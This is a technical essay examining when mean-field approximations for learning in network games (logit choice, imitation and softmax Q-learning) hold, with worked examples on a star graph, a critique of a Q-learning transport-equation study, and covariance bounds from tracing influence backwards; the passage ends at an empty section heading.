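# The mean-field approximation for learning in network games: when correlations between neighbours can be neglected

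## Learning on a network and the two steps of averaging

In a network game, each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on the actions of its neighbours in a graph. The nodes are agents, and links join agents who play with each other. For example, people may choose between two operating systems and gain when their contacts use the same one, or acquaintances may decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other. Agents usually play many times and adjust their actions in response to their payoffs. This is a learning process, and the usual question is how the share of the population playing each action changes over time.

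Even a few dozen agents have too many possible configurations for exact calculation. A mean-field approximation replaces each neighbour's behaviour with an average, so a few deterministic equations can approximate a large random system. The method comes from the statistical physics of phase transitions in materials, as Wuyts and Sieber recount in *Mean-field models of dynamics on networks via moment closure* (2021). Thomas Kurtz justified it mathematically for well-mixed populations, in which every agent interacts with every other. *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* (Keliger and Ráth, 2024) summarises his result that, as the number of agents N grows, the population shares come to follow a differential equation, with random fluctuations of order 1/√N. Game theorists use similar equations for population games, where payoffs depend only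 on the shares of actions in the whole population.

A well-mixed population is a network in which every agent is a neighbour of every other, known as the complete graph. Kurtz's theorems do not directly justify the averaging on other graphs. The averaging ignores correlations between neighbours by treating them as statistically independent, and it ignores differences between agents by treating them all as copies of a single representative. These are separate steps, and either can fail when the other is accurate.

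### The game and three learning rules

Let agent i have dᵢ neighbours (its degree) and choose among m actions. An agent who plays a against an opponent who plays b receives r(a, b). Agent i uses one action against all its neighbours and receives the average payoff

uᵢ(a) = (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ r(a, aⱼ),

where the sum runs over its neighbours j, and aⱼ is the action of j. Some works, among them *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (2012), add the payoffs up instead of averaging them. This matters when degrees differ. With summed payoffs, an agent with twenty neighbours can face payoff differences ten times as large as an agent with two, and so chooses more sharply under the same rule.

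An agent's strategy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action, not the action it actually takes. The three learning rules relevant here differ in how they determine those probabilities.

In softmax Q-learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action, its Q-value. Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, use the simplest version. After playing a and receiving the payoff rᵢ, agent i moves its estimate for a part of the way towards what it has just received:

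Qᵢ(a) ← Qᵢ(a) + α [rᵢ − Qᵢ(a)].

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and the Q-values of the actions not played do not change. The agent then draws its next action from the softmax distribution, choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ(a)). The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours the action with the higher estimate.

Asynchronous logit choice has no memory. At each step chance picks one agent, who chooses in response to the current actions of its neighbours:

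P(i plays a) = exp(βuᵢ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βuᵢ(b)).

The rule has the same exponential form as in Q-learning, but the exponent contains the payoff against the neighbours' current actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks a best response. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* attributes the rule's use in game theory to Lawrence Blume's 1993 work.

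The third rule is imitation. An agent i compares itself with a randomly chosen neighbour j and copies j's action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(uⱼ − uᵢ))).

Equal payoffs give a probability of one half, and the agent sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse. Among the many variants is the "death-birth" rule, under which the agent ignores its own payoff and copies one of its neighbours, with the more successful ones more likely to be copied. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) brings several rules, including this one, under a single formula. Under all these variants, an action that has died out never comes back, whereas under Q-learning and logit choice it can. Without mutation, a finite connected population therefore ends up with every agent playing the same action.

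### Why the exact equations are out of reach

With two actions, A and B, we can write Xᵢ = 1 when agent i plays A and Xᵢ = 0 when it plays B. The marginal probability that agent i plays A is pᵢ = P(Xᵢ = 1), which equals the expected value E[Xᵢ]. A joint probability, such as P(Xᵢ = 1, Xⱼ = 1), describes several agents together. A complete description of N agents with m actions each assigns a joint probability to all mᴺ configurations, which is about 10³⁰ for two actions and 100 agents. Q-learning is even harder to describe exactly, because its state consists of mN real numbers, the Q-values, and the description is a probability density in mN dimensions.

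It would be enough for most purposes to follow the N marginal probabilities. Unfortunately they do not determine their own rates of change. The plainest case is an action that spreads by contact, and Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound*, writes out the exact equations for its epidemic version. Let an agent who plays B take up A at rate c for each neighbour who plays A, and let an agent who plays A drop back to B at rate 1. Then

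dpᵢ/dt = −pᵢ + c Σⱼ P(Xᵢ = 0, Xⱼ = 1).

The right-hand side contains probabilities for pairs. The equation for a pair contains probabilities for triples, since a third agent may change the action of either member. Van Mieghem shows that, in general, the equation for n agents contains joint probabilities for n + 1, until n reaches N and there are 2ᴺ equations. Under logit choice, the equation for a single agent already contains the joint probabilities of its whole neighbourhood, because the agent's choice probability is a nonlinear function of the number of neighbours who play A.

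What separates a joint probability from the marginal ones is the covariance. For any two random quantities,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

and for two neighbours in the contact model this gives

P(Xᵢ = 0, Xⱼ = 1) = (1 − pᵢ)pⱼ − Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

The covariance between neighbours can matter as much as the marginals. Suppose two neighbours each play A half the time in a game that pays 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is 1/2 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same action. The marginals are the same in both cases, but the covariance is 0 in the first and 1/4 in the second.

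A closure is an assumption that expresses unknown joint probabilities through simpler known ones, so that the equations can be solved. The simplest closure sets the covariance between neighbours to zero. The pair approximation keeps the joint probabilities of pairs and assumes independence only for larger groups. In the contact model, setting the covariance to zero overstates the spread of A, because agents who play A tend to have caught it from one another, so they cluster and the covariance is positive. Van Mieghem therefore treats the closed equations as an upper bound on the true probabilities.

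### Independent neighbours, then identical agents

Sridhar and Kar (2021), in *Mean-Field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogenous Interactions*, set the two steps side by side, and one of their examples serves well here. It is a coordination game with logit choice. Action A pays the share of an agent's neighbours who play A, and action B pays twice the share who play B. If the share playing A is y, then A pays more than B by y − 2(1 − y) = 3y − 2, so A is the better choice only when more than two thirds of the neighbours play it. Each agent revises its action at random times, on average once per unit of time. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the exact equation is

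dpᵢ/dt = E[σ(β(3Yᵢ − 2))] − pᵢ,

where Yᵢ is the random share of i's neighbours who currently play A.

Step one puts the expected share in place of the random one:

dpᵢ/dt = σ(β(3yᵢ − 2)) − pᵢ, with yᵢ = (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ pⱼ, for i = 1, …, N.

This is the individual-level mean field, often called the N-intertwined mean-field approximation (NIMFA) or the quenched mean field. It has one equation per agent, compared with 2ᴺ equations in the exact description, and still includes the whole graph through the averages yᵢ. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* (2022) attributes the error in this step entirely to dynamical correlation between nodes.

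For a curved rule such as logit choice, the mean-field formula can be wrong even when neighbours are independent. Suppose an agent has two independent neighbours, each playing A with probability 1/2, and let β = 10. The share Yᵢ of neighbours playing A is then 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The agent's true probability of choosing A is about 0.25, nearly all of it from the case where both neighbours play A. The mean-field formula sets the share to 1/2 and gives 0.007. This gap arises without any covariance between neighbours, because the average of a curved function differs from the function's value at the average. It closes only as the degree grows, because the share of A among many independent neighbours is usually close to its mean.

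Step two replaces all N agents by one. A single number x stands for the probability of A everywhere, and it also stands for the share of A in every neighbourhood:

dx/dt = σ(β(3x − 2)) − x.

This is the representative-agent mean field, also known as the classical or homogeneous mean field. The graph has gone from it altogether. To find what went with the graph, Sridhar and Kar average the N individual-level equations. The result is the representative-agent equation plus a remainder, which in this game is

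(1/N) Σᵢ [σ(β(3yᵢ − 2)) − σ(β(3p̄ − 2))],

where p̄ is the mean of all the pᵢ. The remainder is zero when every agent's neighbourhood average equals the population average. One case where this holds is a population in which all agents start with the same probability of playing A. With averaged payoffs they then stay identical for ever under the individual-level equations, whatever the graph, and step two costs nothing. Trouble starts when agents differ and the graph puts particular kinds of agent next to each other.

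### Four agents on a star

Four agents are enough to show this. One agent, the centre, is linked to three others, the leaves, which have no other links. The game is still the coordination game with β = 10, and at the start the leaves play A and the centre plays B.

The representative-agent equation starts from x = 3/4, the share of A in the population. That is above the threshold of two thirds, so x rises and the population settles on A.

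The individual-level equations start from the same configuration. The leaves behave alike, so with p₀ for the centre and p₁ for a leaf, four equations reduce to two:

dp₀/dt = σ(10(3p₁ − 2)) − p₀

dp₁/dt = σ(10(3p₀ − 2)) − p₁.

Each leaf's only neighbour, the centre, plays B, so the leaves move towards B. The centre's neighbours all play A, so it moves towards A. After about 0.4 units of time, p₁ drops below two thirds, while p₀ has risen only to about one third. From then on B gives everyone a higher payoff, and all four probabilities fall almost to zero. The two approximations therefore predict opposite conventions from the same start.

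Neither describes the actual process correctly. The star has only 16 configurations, so the process is easy to follow by hand. With probability 1/4 the centre revises first and switches to A, and the whole star then agrees on A. Otherwise a leaf revises first and switches to B. The centre then has two neighbours playing A and one playing B, so its payoffs tie, and if it revises next it chooses A or B with equal probability. If another leaf switches to B before that, the star settles on B. If we neglect choices with a probability below one in 20,000, summing over the branches gives a probability of 5/14 that the star settles on A and 9/14 that it settles on B. It then stays there for a long time. Across many runs, each agent therefore plays A about 36% of the time, but any two agents almost always agree. Their covariance is about 0.23, close to the maximum for a two-valued variable.

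The representative-agent equation was wrong from the first instant because it doesn't include who is next to whom. The individual-level equations had the right starting point and the right graph. They went wrong because they are deterministic and follow one path, whereas the real process can take either of two, depending on the order of the first few revisions. A star of four agents is a harsh test, since three of them have only one neighbour and the proved error bounds are for agents with many.

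### Correlation within a round, correlation from history, and mere difference

The word "correlation" has several meanings in this literature, and Q-learning helps to separate them. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, each agent computes its strategy from its own Q-values and draws its action separately from the others. Two neighbours' actions in a round are therefore independent given the Q-values. Correlating them given the Q-values would require an additional link, such as a common signal that both agents observe before they choose.

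The actions can still covary from one run of the process to another. Write πᵢ for agent i's probability of playing A given its Q-values. The law of total covariance splits the covariance in two:

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | Q)] + Cov(πᵢ, πⱼ).

The first term is zero because the draws are separate. The second comes from shared history. Agent i's past actions affected j's payoffs and therefore j's Q-values, j's actions affected i's in the same way, and any common neighbour influenced them both. Wang and colleagues draw the initial Q-values independently, so this term starts at zero and can build up only through play. Influence also extends beyond direct neighbours. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, stresses that although each player meets only a few others, any two players interact indirectly through a chain of such meetings.

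Neighbours' strategies can differ without being correlated. If one agent plays A with a fixed probability of 0.9 and its neighbour with a fixed probability of 0.1, their covariance is zero and they both play A in 9% of rounds. Replacing both strategies with their average, 0.5, raises that figure to 25%. This error comes entirely from step two. It is easy to mistake for correlation, because a researcher who counts how often linked agents agree in a single snapshot of a network will find a strong pattern wherever similar agents are linked, or dissimilar ones. At the start of the star example, every link joins an A to a B, so linked agents always disagree, but all the covariances are zero because the starting configuration is the same in every run.

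Papers on learning in networks often combine both steps in one assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that, given the population-average strategy, the actions of an agent's neighbours are mutually independent (step one) and that each neighbour plays every action with its population-average probability (step two). When a simulation departs from the resulting equation, we cannot tell from the size of the gap which step failed.

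## Deriving a one-agent equation for Q-learning on a graph, and testing it

Wang and colleagues begin with the Q-learning rule, derive one equation for the whole population, and compare it with simulations on four kinds of network. Following their derivation line by line shows where each averaging step enters and what it leaves out. Their model includes a shared environment, such as a pasture, whose condition n lies between 0 (depleted) and 1 (abundant). The payoffs depend on n, and n rises or falls with the average level of cooperation. Because n stays constant within a round, the derivation can treat the payoffs r(a, b) as given.

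### From one agent's update to an average payoff

Let πᵢ(a) be the probability that agent i plays action a, given its Q-values. Let yᵢ(a) be the average of this probability over i's neighbours, and π̄(a) its average over the whole population. Since an agent updates only the action it plays, and all agents draw separately, the expected change given everyone's Q-values at the start of a round is

E[ΔQᵢ(a)] = α πᵢ(a) [Σ_b r(a, b) yᵢ(b) − Qᵢ(a)].

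The equation so far is exact. The bracket is the gap between the expected payoff and the agent's estimate, and the factor πᵢ(a) appears because the agent learns about an action only as often as it tries it. But yᵢ(b) is difficult to track, because knowing it in every round would require following the Q-values of every neighbour, and of their neighbours in turn.

Wang and colleagues remove it with their assumption of independent neighbours who all play the population-average strategy. The numbers of neighbours who play each action then follow a multinomial distribution. For an agent with d neighbours, the probability that η_b of them play b, for each action b, is

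P(η) = d! Π_b [π̄(b)^η_b / η_b!].

With four neighbours and a cooperation probability of one half, for instance, the chances of finding 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cooperators are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. A configuration η pays the agent (1/d) Σ_b η_b r(a, b), and the average over all configurations is

μ(a) = Σ_b r(a, b) π̄(b).

The population average replaces the neighbourhood average, and the formula has no term for any other individual agent. The degree also cancels, as Wang and colleagues point out, so an agent with four neighbours has the same expected payoff as one with forty.

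### What correlation does to the payoff

This result holds under a weaker assumption than the multinomial distribution. Correlation among the neighbours themselves doesn't affect the mean payoff, because the payoff is a sum over neighbours, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the terms depend on each other. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a cooperator's four neighbours each cooperate half the time, its expected payoff is 1.5 per neighbour, whether the neighbours choose independently or all do the same thing.

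It does affect the spread. If the actions of any two neighbours have correlation ρ, the share of cooperators among d neighbours has variance

π̄(1 − π̄) [1 + (d − 1)ρ] / d,

where π̄ is the average probability of cooperating. In the example, the standard deviation of the cooperator's payoff is 0.75 with independent neighbours and 1.5 with identical ones. The mean payoff is safe only because payoffs add up over neighbours. Suppose instead that a joint project succeeds when at least three of the four neighbours cooperate. The chance of success is 5/16 if they are independent and 1/2 if they always agree.

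Dependence between an agent and its own neighbours is a different matter, and it survives even when payoffs are additive. If we average the exact equation over all agents, the mean change in the estimate for a is

α { π̄(a) [Σ_b r(a, b) ȳ(b) − Q̄(a)] + Σ_b r(a, b) Cov(πᵢ(a), yᵢ(b)) − Cov(πᵢ(a), Qᵢ(a)) }.

ȳ and Q̄ are the population averages of yᵢ and Qᵢ. The covariances are over the agents in a single round, not over repeated runs, so they include fixed differences between agents as well as correlation built up through play.

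On a graph where all degrees are equal, ȳ is the same as π̄. On other graphs, ȳ gives well-connected agents more weight. On the four-agent star, the centre is the only neighbour of three agents, so it has a weight of 3/4 in ȳ but only 1/4 in π̄.

The covariance c between an agent's probability of cooperating, πᵢ, and its neighbours' average, yᵢ, is the part that depends on how the graph arranges agents. It is positive if cooperative agents tend to have cooperative neighbours. With the payoffs above, it adds 3c to the braces for cooperation and −4c to those for defection. Clustering therefore makes cooperation look better, and defection worse, than they would if every agent faced the population average. The assumption about neighbours sets this term to zero.

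### The agent's own choice probability

The remaining covariance, between an agent's probability of playing an action and its estimate of that action, has nothing to do with the network. Wang and colleagues at first keep each agent's own πᵢ(a) in the expected change. They then replace it with the population average too, so that a representative agent with estimate q(a) changes it at the rate

v(a) = α π̄(a) [μ(a) − q(a)].

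This loses something even in a well-mixed population. Softmax learners mostly play the actions they value highly, so agents with a high estimate of an action's value test that estimate more often than agents with a low one.

Suppose half the agents play an action with probability 0.9 and value it at 4, while the other half play it with probability 0.1 and value it at 1. The action pays 3 on average. (Softmax choice with β = 2 gives these probabilities if the two groups value the alternative at about 2.9 and 2.1.) The enthusiasts' estimates fall by 0.9α per round and the sceptics' estimates rise by 0.2α, so the mean change is

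½ [0.9 (3 − 4) + 0.1 (3 − 1)] α = −0.35α.

With the population average of 0.5 for everyone, it becomes

½ [0.5 (3 − 4) + 0.5 (3 − 1)] α = +0.25α.

The average estimate now rises when it should fall. The two results differ by 0.6α, which is α times the covariance between choice probability and estimate. The averaged formula would be correct if each agent i multiplied its learning rate for action a by π̄(a)/πᵢ(a) to compensate for trying some actions less often than other agents do.

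### The transport equation

With m actions, each agent is a point in an m-dimensional space of Q-values, and a large population is a cloud of such points. Let p(q, t) be the density of the cloud at q. If the points move with velocity v, the density changes only because agents flow in and out of each small region:

∂p/∂t = −Σ_a ∂/∂q(a) [p(q, t) v(a)].

The average strategy comes from the same density:

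π̄(a) = ∫ [exp(βq(a)) / Σ_b exp(βq(b))] p(q, t) dq.

We have to solve the two together because the density determines the average strategy, which determines the payoffs and hence the velocity. For two actions, a density on a plane replaces the 2N Q-values.

This equation doesn't require the agent's own choice probability to be replaced by an average, because the softmax formula gives it at every point q. In *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (2019), Hu, Leung and Leung derived a transport equation for well-mixed populations that uses the agent's own softmax probability in the velocity where Wang and colleagues have π̄(a). Their equation is no harder to close, and it gives the correct sign in the example above.

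Both velocities are zero exactly when every agent's estimate q(a) equals μ(a), because a softmax learner plays every action with positive probability. Averaging the agent's own choice therefore changes the speed and path of learning but not the rest points. In a game with one stable rest point, the error is temporary. If there are several, the error in the path can lead to the wrong rest point.

There is evidence that such details determine outcomes. *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2022) tested an older model, the replicator equation for Q-learning, which tracks strategies but not the Q-values behind them and in effect updates the estimate for every action in every round. In one game, agents choose between Mac and Windows computers, and the payoffs change after ten rounds. The replicator model predicted that the population would soon settle on Mac,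 but in all 100 simulation runs with 1,000 agents it settled on Windows. A transport equation that used each agent's own choice probability followed the simulations closely.

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll and colleagues (2025) make the same point about two learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue that models that ignore how often an agent updates each action describe a different algorithm. In the actual algorithm, the two learners can seem settled on cooperation for a long time before cooperation breaks down, and a model must include the update frequencies to explain this.

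### The fluctuations that the equation drops

The transport equation moves each agent by its expected change and ignores random deviations from that change. It also replaces discrete rounds with continuous time. At the learning rate of 0.4 that Wang and colleagues use, an agent who keeps playing an action closes 40% of the gap between estimate and payoff each round, compared with 33% in the continuous version. In the 2022 derivation by Hu and colleagues, the neglected terms vanish only as the learning step goes to zero.

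Leung, Hu and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning*, calculated the missing variance in 2022 for agents who meet m random opponents in each round. In the notation used here, it is

Var[ΔQ(a)] = α² π(a)(1 − π(a)) [μ(a) − Q(a)]² + (α²/m) π(a) s²(a),

where s²(a) is the variance of the payoff from a against one random opponent. The term with the square bracket comes from the agent's own random choice of action, and more opponents do not reduce it. The term with 1/m comes from sampling few opponents. On a graph, correlation among neighbours comes back in here. With ρ = 0.2, four neighbours give as much variation as 2.5 independent ones, and sixteen give as much as four. It is also variation of a more stubborn kind, because neighbours with a shared history stay similar from round to round, so an agent can't average it out by playing longer.

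Even with independent sampling, Q-values can vary widely. For an action that an agent plays repeatedly against independent draws, the variance of its Q-value settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single round's payoff. At α = 0.4 the factor is 1/4. For a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with four neighbours who each cooperate half the time, the standard deviation of the estimate is then 0.5. At β = 2, a shift of one standard deviation changes the odds of defecting by a factor of 2.7. The effect on the population average may be much smaller because high and low estimates partly offset each other, but they need not cancel completely because the softmax curve is nonlinear.

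Leung and colleagues found that with one or two opponents per round, the deterministic 2019 model deviated clearly from simulations of a stag hunt, a game in which hunting stag pays best if others do the same and hunting hare is safer. The model also failed in hawk-dove, where the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to yield. When agents started with all Q-values at zero, the share hunting stag settled at one half for very large m and at a higher level for small m. Their stag hunt is a sensitive case because, at their β of 2, the deterministic model has a rest point at one half, but the pull back towards it vanishes for small deviations. Opponents changed at random in every round, so lasting correlation between particular pairs had little chance to form. A result that varies with the number of partners therefore does not prove that neighbour correlation is the cause.

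### The test on four kinds of network

Wang and colleagues simulated random regular graphs, in which every agent has the same degree; Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which agents are linked at random; Barabási–Albert graphs, which have a few highly connected hubs; and random geometric graphs, in which agents scattered in space link to those nearby. In the main comparison, N was 1,000, the mean degree was 4 and β was 2, and the agents started from three different distributions of Q-values. The transport equation closely matched the average of 100 runs on all but the random geometric graphs, where there was a visible gap, mostly in the environmental state n.

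They then varied N at mean degrees of 4, 10 and 16, with 100 runs for each point. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the simulated and predicted paths. The error was of order 0.01 for both cooperation and n. It generally fell as N grew and was largest at degree 4, though for n the trend with N and degree had some small reversals.

An error of 0.01 is small, and part of it comes from the random variation of a finite population rather than from the approximation, because the researchers computed the error for each run before averaging. If the agents' cooperation probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 1,000 independent agents has a standard deviation of about 0.006. This part of the error disappears as N grows, whereas an error due to correlation at a fixed degree would level off above zero. One could separate the two by averaging the simulated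 paths before computing the error and seeing what remains at large N.

Agents with no neighbours are another source of error at degree 4. They make up about 1.8% of an Erdős–Rényi graph of that mean degree. Wang and colleagues give them a payoff of zero whatever they do, so they end up choosing at random, and the transport equation does not include such agents. At degree 10 there are almost none.

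The payoffs make the test mild. They lie between the Prisoner's Dilemma and a "Harmony" game in which cooperation is always better. In the network comparison, a poor environment gives the Harmony payoffs, a rich one gives the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in between the payoffs mix in proportion. If a share y of the neighbours cooperates, cooperation then pays more than defection by

(1 − 2n)(1 + y).

The sign of the advantage depends only on n. Neighbours can change its size by at most a factor of two, but they can never change which action is better. In a coordination game, by contrast, the better action depends entirely on what the neighbours do.

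The environment also corrects errors in the level of cooperation. With the standard settings, n rises when average cooperation is above one third and falls when it is below. In both the simulated network and the transport equation, n can therefore settle between its limits only if cooperation is at one third. The equation could be considerably wrong about the effect of neighbours and still predict the right long-run level of cooperation. The error would appear in n, which has to reach whatever value keeps cooperation at one third (about 0.63 in the mean-field equations). This fits the gap on random geometric graphs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from stronger local correlations, which is plausible, but they did not measure correlations.

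The same settings can make the error from averaging the agent's own choice hard to detect. One of the three starting conditions gives both actions the same payoffs and the same spread of initial Q-values. If the equation used each agent's own choice probability, the mean estimate for either action would at first fall by roughly 0.1α per round, while the averaged equation leaves it unchanged. Softmax choice depends only on the difference between the two estimates, so an equal fall in both has almost no effect on cooperation.

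Wang and colleagues also ran the two games with fixed payoffs on a Barabási–Albert graph, and the equation was again accurate. Its rest points are at about 98% cooperation in Harmony and 10% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Covariance can only be small when nearly all agents choose the same action.

The reinforcing environment, where a rich pasture favours cooperation and cooperation enriches the pasture, would have been the harder test. Its long-run outcome depends on the starting conditions and on how fast the environment reacts. In one series that started with little cooperation, a fast response exhausted the pasture and cooperation stayed low, while the slowest response gave cooperation time to grow to a high level. These results come from the transport equation alone, with no network simulations for comparison. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, an early error of 0.01 could change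 which one the equation predicts.

### Earlier models of the distribution of Q-values

Earlier models differ in whom an agent meets and in which parts of the agent's randomness they keep. In 2022, *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*, by Chu, Li and colleagues, introduced the multinomial distribution of neighbours' actions for graphs on which all agents have the same degree. The table lists each group's assumptions and simulations. All the groups used 100 runs per setting.

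| Model | Whom an agent meets | Choice probability in the velocity | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2019 | Random opponents | Own | 1,000 agents with 50 or 999 opponents; Prisoner's Dilemma, stag hunt, hawk-dove, choosing sides |
| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | The whole population, through its action shares | Own | 1,000 agents; product choice, public goods, a crowded bar |
| Leung and colleagues, 2022 | m random opponents | Own, with fluctuations added | 2,000 agents; Prisoner's Dilemma, stag hunt, hawk-dove, rock-paper-scissors |
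| Chu and colleagues, 2022 | Neighbours on a regular graph | Own | 100 agents with degrees from 2 to 99; Prisoner's Dilemma, hawk-dove, common interest |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Neighbours on four kinds of graph | Population average | N varied, mean degrees 4, 10 and 16; games between Harmony and Prisoner's Dilemma |

The 2019 paper justifies its averaging by expanding the payoff around the population's mean strategy and keeping only the first-order term. This is exact for two-player games, because the expected payoff is linear in the opponent's strategy. The remaining error comes from the chance that a round's opponents differ from the population, but simulations with 50 random opponents already matched those with 999.

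On a graph, agents keep the same partners. Chu and colleagues found that agents with fewer neighbours cooperated more in their Prisoner's Dilemma, though the difference was slight when defection offered little temptation. The mean payoff cannot explain this, because the number of neighbours (the degree) cancels from it and, for the same reason, from their published equation. Yet the curves they computed from the model vary with the degree and agree with the simulations. Presumably the computation moves agents with different neighbour configurations by different amounts, and so keeps some of the spread that is lost by using a mean velocity.

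In 2025, Liu, Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to other networks, including random and scale-free graphs, in *A formal model for multiagent Q-learning on graphs*. They again combined mean-field theory with a count of the possible neighbour configurations. Yuan and colleagues have since used a pair approximation for Q-learning on networks.

Chu and colleagues ran their Prisoner's Dilemma on both lattices and random regular graphs, and this comparison is more direct evidence about the effect of correlation than the size of any single error. On a triangular lattice, an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, which is rare on a large random graph of the same degree. Their model cannot represent this difference, yet its predictions fitted the results on both kinds of graph. For that game and learning rule, the correlations that a lattice adds seem to have had little effect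 on average cooperation.

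## How neighbours become correlated, and which networks keep it small

Chu and colleagues found about the same level of cooperation on a triangular lattice as on a random graph. Counting the ways one agent can affect another makes this easier to understand. If every agent has d neighbours and receives the average payoff over them, each neighbour contributes 1/d of the payoff. Correlation between agents builds up from influences of this size.

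### Where the dependence comes from

The most obvious source of correlation between neighbours is the link itself. If j switches from B to A, the share of A among i's neighbours rises by 1/d. In the coordination game from the first section, with β = 10, this changes i's probability of choosing A by at most about 7.5/d, or 0.075 with 100 neighbours. With four neighbours, a switch that takes the number playing A from two to three raises i's probability of choosing A from under 1% to 92%.

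A common neighbour makes two agents more alike by influencing both. Each influence is of size 1/d, so one common neighbour contributes about 1/d² and k of them contribute about k/d². Two linked agents have at most d − 1 common neighbours, so the total stays below 1/d however many triangles the graph contains. On a triangular lattice, where d is 6 and k is 2, the common neighbours contribute about 2/36, compared with 1/6 for the influence in each direction along the link, so the triangles add fairly little to the correlation that the link already produces.

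An agent's influence can also return to it, as when agent i affects its neighbour j and j's changed behaviour later affects i. Each such round trip has a strength of 1/d × 1/d, and i has d neighbours, so the total is 1/d even on a tree, which has no cycles. For longer round trips, at most d^(L−1) routes of L steps start and end at i, because the last step has to lead back to i. Each route has a strength of 1/d^L, so all the routes of a given length together contribute at most 1/d.

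An example from Keliger and Ráth shows how the mean-field equations mishandle this returning influence. Agent i starts with A with probability 1/2, and everyone else starts with B. A spreads by contact, and nobody ever gives it up. In the actual process, i's probability of playing A stays at 1/2, since the others can only have caught A from i. In the individual-level equations, i's neighbours acquire a small probability of playing A, which then raises i's own probability above 1/2 because the equations treat the neighbours' states as independent of i's.

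A higher degree does not reduce correlation between starting strategies. If a public announcement makes everyone start with A in half the runs and with B in the other half, the covariance of every pair starts at 1/4 on any graph. We can remove this initial correlation by solving the equations separately for each starting configuration. The bounds below assume independent starting states.

### Tracing influence backwards

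Keliger and Ráth turn this counting into a proof by asking which agents could have affected agent i by time t. In the simplest version of their model, each ordered pair of neighbours has a random clock, and when the clock for (j, i) rings, j's state may change i's. Imitation fits this description because i looks at one neighbour at a time.

1. Start at time t with a set that contains only i, and move backwards in time.
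2. Whenever a clock rings at which some agent could have influenced a member of the set, add that agent, even if the ring changed nothing.
3. At time zero, call the result the information set Hᵢ(t). The starting states of its members and the rings that point at them completely determine i's state at time t.
4. Construct Hⱼ(t) for a second agent j in the same way. If the two sets have no member in common, the states of i and j depend on separate starting states and separate clocks. Given the sets, they are independent.

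Dependence can therefore come only from cases where the sets overlap. To make this precise, split both E[XᵢXⱼ] and E[Xᵢ]E[Xⱼ] into a part from disjoint sets and a part from overlapping sets. The disjoint parts are identical and cancel. Each of the remaining parts lies between zero and the probability of overlap, so

|Cov(Xᵢ(t), Xⱼ(t))| ≤ P(Hᵢ(t) and Hⱼ(t) overlap).

The cancellation must also account for the fact that two sets share clocks once they have met, so they no longer grow independently. Keliger and Ráth show that the probability of overlap is still the same as for two sets that grow with separate clocks. We can therefore calculate it by letting j's set grow in a fresh period of time after i's, which joins the two periods into one of length 2t. If influence is equally strong in both directions, the probability of overlap is the probability that a rumour starting at i reaches j by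 time 2t, where the rumour crosses each link at the rate at which one agent influences the other.

### A ring and a random regular graph

If each agent looks at a random neighbour once per unit of time on average, the rumour crosses each link at rate 1/d. On a ring, d is 2 and the rumour spreads as an unbroken stretch that grows at both ends at rate 1/2. By time 2t, the number of its steps in one direction follows a Poisson distribution with mean t. It has reached a given neighbour with probability 1 − exp(−t), which is 0.63 at t = 1. This is useless as a bound on the covariance between neighbours, because the covariance of two-valued variables can't exceed 1/4 anyway. For agents ten places apart, the probability at t = 1 is about one in nine million.

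On a large random regular graph, short cycles are rare, so the rumour nearly always reaches a neighbour directly or not at all. The probability that it reaches a given neighbour is then about 1 − exp(−2t/d), which is close to 2t/d when d is large. The rumour spreads faster among agents further away than it does on the ring, because it branches at every step.

The expected number of agents it reaches by time 2t, divided by N, is an upper bound on the variance of the population share. The table gives both bounds for 10,000 agents at t = 1.

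| Network | Bound on covariance of neighbours | Expected number reached | Bound on standard deviation of population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, degree 2 | 0.63 | 3.0 | 0.017 |
| Random regular, degree 10 | 0.18 | 5.9 | 0.024 |
| Random regular, degree 100 | 0.02 | 7.2 | 0.027 |

The ring has the worst bound for neighbours but the best for the population share. The bounds weaken over time as the number of agents reached grows, which happens in proportion to t on the ring but exponentially on the random graphs. With 10,000 agents of degree 10, the bound on the population share is uninformative after about t = 6.

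The method works less well for other learning rules. An agent using logit choice looks at its whole neighbourhood at once, so its information set can gain d members at a single revision. Keliger and Ráth allow for influence by groups, but their general bound grows exponentially with group size. Their theorems do not cover Q-learning, because Q-values are continuous and all agents update together. The backward argument still shows that, with fixed payoffs and independent initial Q-values, an agent's Q-values after t rounds depend only on agents at most t links away, so two agents more than 2t links apart are exactly independent. But the information sets of neighbours overlap after one round, so the argument gives no useful bound for them.

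### A predictable average can still be the wrong one

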